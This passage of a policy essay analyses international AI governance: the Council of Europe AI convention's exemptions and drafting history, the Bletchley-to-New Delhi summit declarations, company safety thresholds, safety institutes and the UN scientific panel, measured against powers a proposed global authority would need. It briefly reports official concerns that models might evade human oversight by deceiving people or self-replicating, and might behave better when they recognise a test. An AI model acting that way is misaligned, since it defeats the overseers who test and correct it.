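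The drafters intended that a system would in principle have to comply once its developer made it available, and that its design and development would then have to comply too. A company that plans to sell a model therefore has a reason to assess and document risks while training it. But the obligation arises only on release, which is too late if the model escapes control or someone steals it before then. The convention also does not define "made available for use". If a company kept a model to itself and used it only to write software and run experiments, a government could argue either that the model had been made available for use or that it had not.

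Article 25 partly limits the exemption. Parties must exchange useful information about significant risks, including risks that have arisen in research, but only "as appropriate". A government that learned of an alarming laboratory result should normally tell the other parties, but the article does not require the laboratory to tell the government.

Even without the research exemption, a party could keep private training outside the convention's detailed obligations by choosing "other appropriate measures", and it could treat a state laboratory's work as national security or defence. Training an unreleased frontier model is therefore outside the convention in nearly every realistic case.

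### What the convention requires

Where the convention does apply, its main requirement, in Article 16, is that parties have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used AI to rank applicants for public housing, for example, somebody would have to check whether the system disadvantages a particular group, record the finding, correct any problem and keep watching for new ones. Where appropriate, the party must also require tests before anyone first uses the system and after significant changes to it.

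Under Article 14, a rejected applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires parties to try to ensure, where the context requires it, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The provisions on documentation and procedural safeguards apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and each party decides which systems those are.

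Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet these duties need not pass new laws. The drafters also write that they wanted parties to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

Article 16(4), the provision closest to the plans, requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can comply by examining such a use and deciding that a milder measure is enough. The article concerns uses of AI, so it might lead a government to prohibit emotion recognition in schools, but it gives no obvious reason to consider prohibiting a training run.

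Each party must set up or designate independent bodies with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Existing agencies can do this work, and some may be part of government departments if they are independent enough in practice. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The Conference brings together representatives of all the parties. It monitors the parties through their own reports but cannot verify those reports. It can discuss new technology, hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the convention, propose amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Its recommendations are not binding. It cannot inspect a company or a ministry, order anyone to hand over documents, rule that a party has broken the convention or fine a violator. Its nearest thing to a penalty is the power to restrict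 the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious human rights violations.

The Conference also has no fixed timetable and cannot change the rules. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, must approve any amendment, and then every party must accept it. Any party can leave at any time with a little over three months' notice.

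### How negotiators weakened the text

Some of these provisions were originally much stronger. In June 2022, the committee's chair proposed the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It applied to both public and private actors and excluded only national defence. It would have banned certain kinds of social scoring and barred public authorities from using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

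It also required parties to make a moratorium or ban legally possible for AI systems that posed unacceptable risks. National procedures for this had to cover "design, development and application". Independent reviews could lift a ban once the risks had fallen far enough. No later draft came as close to providing the powers to stop dangerous development and decide when it may resume. But each state would have exercised these powers by itself, and the test for using them was a threat to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with no mention of global catastrophe.

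The zero draft would have let the parties change technical rules without a new treaty. An appendix would have set out a common method for assessing risks, and the parties could have revised it by unanimous decision, effective thirty days after notification. The appendix was still blank. Parties to a dispute could also have agreed to take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

By January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had dropped the list of banned practices and the appendix. It would still have required states to have a legal power to impose bans, but only on "certain applications" of AI and no longer on its development. The chair prepared this version too, and it does not show whether any government had asked for the changes.

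Outsiders could also see less of the drafting that month. According to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, some civil society groups that opposed biometric surveillance complained that they had been excluded from the drafting process, reportedly at the United States' proposal. The committee as a whole still had 68 observers from civil society and industry.

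The dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies is better documented. In June 2023, *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, from the news site Euractiv, reported an American-led push to exclude them. According to a summary posted with the article, the United States proposed that the treaty cover only the public sector and that countries could choose to extend it to the private sector. The European Commission prepared to oppose this because it was worried about human rights in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*.

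The research exemption first appeared a month later, in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The chair had written the draft with the secretariat, and the committee had not yet discussed it. It still required states to "put in place mechanisms" for banning certain uses. It also let the Conference of the Parties reinterpret the definition of AI as the technology changed, a modest version of the power to update technical rules. That provision had disappeared by December.

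The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* of 18 December 2023 shows how far apart the negotiators were. It contains three versions of the scope clause. One would have covered everyone equally, another would have bound public authorities but required only "appropriate steps" for private entities, and a third would have had states address risks from companies "progressively". A separate proposal would have expressly included research in the treaty. The draft also contains four versions of a national security clause, one of which would have let each state decide which measures it needed. None of these is attributed to a government, so it is unclear who pressed hardest for the security exemption.

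The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that bound private companies, according to the American law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe. When diplomats met in Strasbourg to finish the text, the treaty was close to collapse over the American position, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, an appeal signed by Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many other groups, called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for national security or defence.

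Negotiators let each party choose how to deal with private companies. The United States and its allies could leave companies to their domestic policies, while the EU could apply the treaty to companies in its own market. Every party had to accept at least a general duty to address risks from private companies and to declare how it would do so. Negotiators probably accepted this compromise to get more countries to join, and all five governments that had threatened to stay out later signed. When the Council of Europe adopted the treaty, its Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, stressed the support of like-minded states on different continents, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported.

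Negotiators weakened other provisions in the last three months. Three of the four December options on security had exempted only "essential" interests, and only "if" a state acted consistently with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Negotiators also replaced the duty to create mechanisms for a ban with a duty to assess the need for one, and removed an article protecting whistleblowers. They added a clause that lets the central government of a federation limit what it promises on behalf of its states or provinces, which suits the United States, Canada and Switzerland.

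The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, also regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked negotiators to reconsider the security exemption and the near-total exclusion of private companies, according to ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024), but ministers adopted the text with both in place.

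### Signatures without ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

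Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, according to another Council of Europe notice (2026). No EU country has signed separately, so the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from outside the EU. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump's dismissal of international AI governance makes an American ratification unlikely for now.

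The convention was not in force in December 2026. Some websites wrongly state that it entered into force in November 2025, when nobody had yet ratified it. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database usually records changes within about a month, according to its log. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived in late September and not yet been recorded there, the convention could not take effect before 1 January 2027.

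Only three signatories had declared how they would treat companies. Norway made the broadest declaration, a one-sentence promise to apply the convention's principles and obligations to the activities of private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

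The EU's version names placing AI on the market, making it available and using it, so it does not clearly extend to a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house. It also relies on a law the EU had already passed, so the EU's ratification, the only one so far, has probably changed little for companies. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make their choice, and the United States had not yet made one.

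### The convention and the eight powers

The convention gives no international body any of the eight powers. The table shows what it contains instead, and whether each power was struck, postponed or never tabled. "Never tabled" means the power appears in neither the drafts from June 2022 to December 2023 nor the final text, though a delegate may have raised it in a closed meeting.

| Power | What the convention provides | What happened to the rest |
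|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban or cap | Each party assesses whether to ban certain uses | Struck: a list of banned uses; equal coverage of companies. Never tabled: a cap on training; a ban binding armed forces |
| 2. Chips | Nothing | Never tabled |
| 3. Inspection | National oversight bodies; parties' own reports | Struck: protection of whistleblowers. Never tabled: international inspectors |
| 4. Stopping | Nothing | Struck: national procedures for banning development. Never tabled: an international power to stop a run |
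| 5. Research | Most research before release is exempt | Struck: express coverage of research. Never tabled: limits on dangerous research |
| 6. Penalties and withdrawal | No penalties; exit on about three months' notice | Struck: optional arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice. Never tabled: penalties; limits on withdrawal |
| 7. Changing rules | Every party must accept an amendment | Struck: a risk method that the parties could revise. Postponed: further instruments on specific issues |
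| 8. Resumption | Nothing | Struck: national reviews for lifting a ban. Never tabled: an international decision |

The convention's only postponement is weak. The preamble allows for further instruments, such as protocols, but the convention sets no date for them and only lets the Conference consider whether to add anything. The drafters also expect parties that do not apply the convention's obligations to private actors, such as companies, to develop their approaches over time, but the convention does not oblige them to.

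One could reasonably reply that a human rights treaty should be judged by its own purpose. The drafters limited the convention to the Council of Europe's mandate and did not set out to regulate AI technology as such. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty makes sense only in the context of the organization that negotiated it, which affected how it treats public authorities and private actors. A tenant wrongly refused a flat by an algorithm needs an explanation and somewhere to complain, and a register of AI chips would not help her. On this view, the entries marked "never tabled" reveal very little about whether governments would accept such powers elsewhere.

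That reply does not answer the criticism of the exemptions, because companies and security services can violate human rights too. Türk and the Parliamentary Assembly judged the treaty as a human rights instrument and still found it inadequate. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers the convention a flexible, technology-neutral foundation but expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness.

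The fight over companies is also relevant to the plans. Five governments, including that of the leading AI power, threatened to stay out of the treaty over obligations on companies that mostly amount to assessing risks and giving people a remedy. MIRI's agreement would make the same companies ask foreign inspectors for permission to train a model. A government might accept for the sake of survival what it refuses for the sake of privacy or equal treatment, but the negotiations in Strasbourg didn't test this.

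## The summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Council of Europe's treaty is about human rights, so its omission of superintelligence is not very surprising. The AI summits are a better test of what governments will accept because, according to TIME, they were originally meant to coordinate global action against threats from advanced AI.

By December 2026, governments had held four summits, in Bletchley Park (England), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the five main texts they issued there is legally binding.

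| Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 countries and the European Commission | No | Yes |
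| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley, November 2023

The first declaration, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains the strongest warning of the series. Governments agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They included both misuse and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, but Russia did not sign.

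The governments' commitments to address the danger are much weaker. They "resolve" to cooperate, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. On frontier AI, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so each government can judge when action is appropriate. They hold developers particularly responsible for the safety of powerful systems, but only "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The only item that is easy to check is their expectation of meeting again in 2024, which they did.

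A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recognized the importance of bringing governments and developers together for this work. China had endorsed the same warning as the United States but was not in this group, and the practical work that followed began without it.

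### Seoul, May 2024

Three documents from the Seoul summit are easy to confuse, because heads of government, ministers and companies each issued their own within two days.

The leaders' text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), focuses least on catastrophe. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supports creating government institutes to study AI safety. The leaders only "note" the companies' promises, acknowledging them without endorsing their content.

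The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about the danger than any other summit text. In it, ministers recognized that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating itself without human approval. The second risk is close to the loss of control that MIRI wants to prevent.

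The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". One such threshold might be the point where a model could guide an untrained person through every step of making a pathogen. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit nine months later. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government described this in firmer terms, as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

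Even if the ministers had met their deadline for setting shared thresholds, the statement would not have required any government to stop a model that crossed one. The ministers recognized their role in setting up frameworks to manage risk, but only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording leaves out a model that a company keeps for its own use, much as the Council of Europe convention does. Chinese officials attended the summit and joined the ministers' discussions, but China did not sign the statement.

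### The companies' thresholds

Sixteen companies made the most concrete promises at Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. By February 2025, the UK Government had added other companies to the list. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the promises under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

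Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated and explaining how it would keep its models below them. If it cannot, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would not release models that crossed these thresholds. The companies' commitment is stronger because it also covers development.

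Letting companies set their own thresholds is still very different from giving an authority the power to set a cap. Suppose two companies both promise to stop if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. One counts any improvement on a web search as serious help, while the other counts only a model that could lead a beginner through the whole process. If they train equally capable models, the first may cross its threshold when the second does not. The first can then add a filter that blocks dangerous questions, test the filter itself, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model, without either company breaking its promise.

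Under MIRI's draft, the same cap would bind both companies, whatever they thought of the risk, and many smaller runs would need approval from foreign inspectors. The Seoul commitments involve outsiders much less. Companies take advice on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and can change their approach if they publicly explain why. The commitments include no penalty for a company that ignores its own thresholds.

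An advantage of the companies' approach is that their thresholds can refer to what a model can do, not just how much computation went into it. But a company can test what a model can do only once much of the training is complete, which may be too late if someone steals the model or it escapes control.

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, many of the companies had kept their promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit, although none presented its framework there. Publication was easy to check, but a published framework cannot establish whether a company would actually abandon a valuable model.

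The ministers' plan has a worse record, since the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention thresholds. A working group of 29 states, along with companies, international organizations and civil society groups, met for seven months before the Paris summit, as its co-chairs Singh and Verdier recount in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. But the group mapped the general needs of AI governance, from technical standards to safety frameworks, rather than working toward agreed thresholds.

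The ministers had therefore postponed the question of thresholds to a later date, but that date passed, and neither of the next two summits set another. This also affected the companies' commitments, which say that company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. Without shared thresholds as a common standard, each company was largely left with its own.

### Paris, February 2025

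President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit to convey optimism and opportunity, according to CSIS. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS thinks the larger gathering made consensus much harder, though it helped France attract investment.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development. It applies only to civil uses and does not contain the words "catastrophic", "severe" or "frontier". Its strongest claim about danger is that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the same short paragraph, the signatories commend the first two summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep addressing risks to the integrity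 of information.

Some of the statement's other promises were easier to check. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN scientific panel and dialogue.

China signed, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. The UK government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this objection in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the prime minister's office denied that it was following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of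 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was difficult to see exactly what the government disagreed with.

The UK's explanation for its refusal in Paris looks weaker because, a year later, the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. The government may have lowered its expectations by then, or other considerations may have mattered more in Paris. Either way, the refusal is poor evidence that the UK wanted a stronger international authority.

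The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the US disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance said much more about the administration's attitude in his speech to the summit, saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the transcript published as *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

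Vance called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). But he argued that restricting AI's development now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. That argument is more relevant to plans for a global authority than the missing American signature is, because the Paris statement would not have restricted development.

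People who wanted more safety rules disliked the statement too. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government got the United States and the United Kingdom to sign again. It released the declaration a day later than planned so that more countries could sign, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The AI Impact Summit's list (2026) has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes China and Russia but not Nigeria or Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government-backed reference page, gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations.

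The declaration's passage on safety resembles the Bletchley text. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The newer wording refers to security aspects instead of risks, leaves out actions and no longer calls the matter urgent. The declaration names no specific danger, such as pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control.

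This wording was already in the revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February, more than a week before the summit's leaders met. Negotiators may have weakened an earlier version, but they did not change this part during the extra day at the end.

The New Delhi signatories were unusually careful to show that their declaration was not legally binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the conclusion refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but it did not contain the word "voluntary". In the New Delhi text, governments mostly "recognize" or "take note" of things and never "resolve" to do anything. They recognize industry-led voluntary measures and the Trusted AI Commons, a new online collection of safety tools and benchmarks whose use is optional.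 The text sets no deadline for judging whether a government has kept a promise.

Companies made two further voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Nolan (2026) describes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. They cover data on how people use AI and testing models in different languages and settings, so they add nothing to the Seoul thresholds.

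Some of the declaration's aims conflict with the plans. Its signatories want to make AI resources more affordable and remove barriers to research infrastructure, whereas the authority MIRI proposes would restrict both chips and research. A government that came to New Delhi for wider access to computing power would probably want firm guarantees before letting an authority limit its supply.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to the Oman Observer. His government signed the declaration anyway. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, concluded from the American signature that the text was "another round of generic voluntary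 promises" and that the industry had approved its agenda.

### The institutes and the safety report

The summits did produce some working institutions. The British government launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to carry out safety tests and research, as it told the UK Parliament. The United States, Japan, Singapore and others set up similar bodies. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these bodies in a network, whose founding text is the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to the UK Government, members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor harmful incidents.

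These institutes come closest to the third of the eight powers, inspection. Their staff can test a powerful model and may find dangers that its developer has missed. But the summit texts give them no right of access, so they need the developer's permission. Under the Seoul commitments, companies consider outside evaluations, and share confidential details with governments, "as appropriate".

The summit texts also do not let an institute order a developer to stop if it concludes that a model is too dangerous. The institute can report its findings, but it must then persuade the company or rely on national law. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have to add both compulsory access to models and a duty for developers to pause.

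China was not a founding member of the network. CSIS notes that China announced its own body in early 2025, although it works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes. A network without China can improve testing methods, but it cannot reassure Washington about Chinese laboratories or Beijing about American ones.

Both leading institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

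The names matter less than they may seem to. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are security problems, and an institute that concentrates on them may do more about catastrophic risk than one that also studies bias. The new American task of resisting foreign regulation matters more, because it makes the organization an unlikely starting point for an international inspectorate.

The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley. An interim version appeared before Seoul, and the first full report, with more than 100 contributors, came out shortly before Paris. A second edition followed in February 2026. The ministers at Seoul had resolved to support further reports, one of the few summit promises that governments clearly kept.

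The report serves the first of the four jobs described earlier, assessing evidence. An authority would need such evidence to change its technical rules or decide when development may resume. But no one has to act on the report's findings, and its contributors depend on what developers publish or choose to share.

The summit texts contain nothing close to the remaining powers. They include no controls on chips, no limits on research, and no penalties or restrictions on leaving. Only the companies promised to stop dangerous development, and they decide whether to resume it. None of the eight powers appears to have been formally proposed except the thresholds, which the ministers put off until Paris. But hosts draft these declarations largely in private, so a government may have suggested another without any public record.

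### The value of having the United States and China in one room

The main defence of the summits is that only voluntary texts could have brought the two leading AI powers together. The UK Government (2023) stressed that it had convened the United States, China and other leading AI nations for the first time and had reached a "world-first agreement" on the risks. On this view, the Bletchley warning was a necessary first step, because countries will not negotiate about inspectors until they recognize a shared danger.

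The record supports part of this. Both countries signed a sentence about catastrophic harm, so such language doesn't necessarily make either of them refuse to sign. The institutes and the safety report also grew out of the Bletchley meeting and would be useful under almost any later agreement.

But the defence implies that the first step would lead to others, and the United States and China later agreed to say less about danger. They signed the same declaration only twice, and the catastrophic warning was in the first, while the second hardly mentioned danger. In between, ministers at Seoul wrote the most detailed account of severe risks, which China did not sign, and the United States did not sign the Paris text, which barely mentioned those risks.

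Four summits are too few to show that a larger membership weakens the language. The hosts had different priorities, and the American government changed in January 2025, three weeks before Paris. Those changes, rather than the voluntary format, may explain the weaker language. But the voluntary format is still a poor way to build towards an authority, because each new host or president can drop the previous summit's concerns, as happened with the ministers' thresholds.

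A signature also does not show how much a government took part in the talks. China joined the discussions at Seoul but did not sign. It signed at New Delhi, but a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", as the event overlapped with Chinese New Year.

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the series so that governments could focus on existing commitments, including the planned UN panel. The summits continued, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

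## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and the agency that was put off

Unlike the summits, the United Nations has a permanent membership of 193 states. Its advisers considered an AI agency with powers of inspection and enforcement but did not recommend creating one yet. Governments then set up two much weaker bodies: a scientific panel that summarizes research and a dialogue that meets for up to two days a year.

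### The Advisory Body and the idea of an agency

In June 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He added that only member states could create one. In October he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

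The group's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), lists seven functions for international institutions. They run roughly from those that need the least authority to those that need the most:

1. assessing where AI is heading and building scientific consensus;
2. making different countries' rules compatible with each other and with international norms;
3. harmonizing standards and methods of managing risk;
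4. helping people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit;
5. sharing talent, computing power and data;
6. monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating the response to emergencies;
7. holding states and companies to agreed norms.

The first five functions mostly require information, money and cooperation. For the sixth, the Advisory Body suggested learning from how states report to the IAEA on nuclear safety and to the World Health Organization on disease outbreaks. On the seventh, it could not rule out that the world would need binding rules and global enforcement. Most of the eight powers belong to this last function.

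The final report appeared in September 2024 under the same title. According to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it found that governments, companies and other organizations had adopted hundreds of guides and principles, but that no comprehensive and representative global framework existed. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) states that 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

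The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN. None of these could inspect a data centre or penalize anyone. The Advisory Body also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce.

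There was a reasonable case for putting off the agency. IAEA inspectors compare a country's nuclear material with what it has declared under a safeguards agreement, and in 2024 AI inspectors would have had no comparable agreement to work from. But states can create rules and an inspectorate together, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Advisory Body also did not define how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be for the agency to be reconsidered, and it gave no institution the task of deciding. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the condition has already been met or ever will be, and the postponement has no end date. Experts made the decision, so it is little evidence of what governments themselves would have accepted.

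### What the Global Digital Compact took up

Governments responded within days, adopting the Pact for the Future in the General Assembly on 22 September 2024. The Pact is a wide-ranging set of political commitments, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. One of the Compact's aims is to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*). The Compact is not a treaty and is not legally binding.

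It accepted the recommendations for the panel and the dialogue but left their design to later talks, and it treated several other recommendations more cautiously. Governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to fund AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries, called on standards organizations to cooperate, and asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology in general.

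The Compact mentions neither an agency nor the Advisory Body's condition for reconsidering one, and it covers only the "non-military domain". The agency and the military domain had therefore been left out before negotiations over the panel and the dialogue began. The diplomats in those negotiations had instructions to set up these two bodies and no mandate to design a third.

### Resolution 79/325

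Those negotiations ended on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has a short preamble and twelve paragraphs.

The preamble limits the resolution and both bodies to non-military matters. This excludes AI "for military purposes", but not every technology an army could use. The Panel can study a company's general-purpose model, including the risk that criminals will use it for cyberattacks, but not how an army uses the same model to select targets. A secret training run in a defence ministry's laboratory would almost certainly fall outside its mandate too.

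Paragraph 1 creates the Panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity rather than as government representatives. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. They brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The same paragraph restricts what the members may write. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and produce one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if they wish. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may report that some models behave better when they recognize a test, so test results can make them look safer than they are, but it may not recommend that governments delay the release of such models.

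Under paragraphs 2 and 3, the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China together can therefore supply at most four of the 40 members.

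Paragraphs 4 to 7 of the resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The stated purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to narrow the divide between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not require governments to approve the summary or act on it.

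Paragraph 8 allows for slightly more in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Paragraph 9 asks UN agencies to use the work of both bodies when they help countries build their own AI expertise.

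The Secretary-General supports the two bodies "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public (paragraphs 10 and 11). The Assembly "may" consider during the Compact review whether to continue the arrangements (paragraph 12). That review is also the obvious occasion for strengthening them.

### How the drafts changed

The negotiations lasted eight months. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, reports that negotiators invited civil society, academia and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks and wrote the drafts. They held five readings of the first draft and three of its first revision before issuing three more revisions, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025).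 The drafts do not name the governments behind each change, but public statements by several participants show who wanted which changes.

| Question | First proposals, February and March 2025 | First revision, May 2025 | Adopted text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Panel? | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | 40 members chosen by an appointment committee | 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly |
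| What does it do? | Assessments, forecasts and early warnings | Assessments of existing research | Non-prescriptive assessments of existing research |
| Which permanent body of governments oversees it? | None | A "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year | None; briefings to the Assembly |
| What can the Dialogue lead to? | Non-binding outputs; a summary | A declaration adopted by the Assembly | A summary; "common understandings" in 2027 |
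| Does it cover military AI? | No reference in the proposals' main provisions | No reference in published accounts | Expressly excluded |

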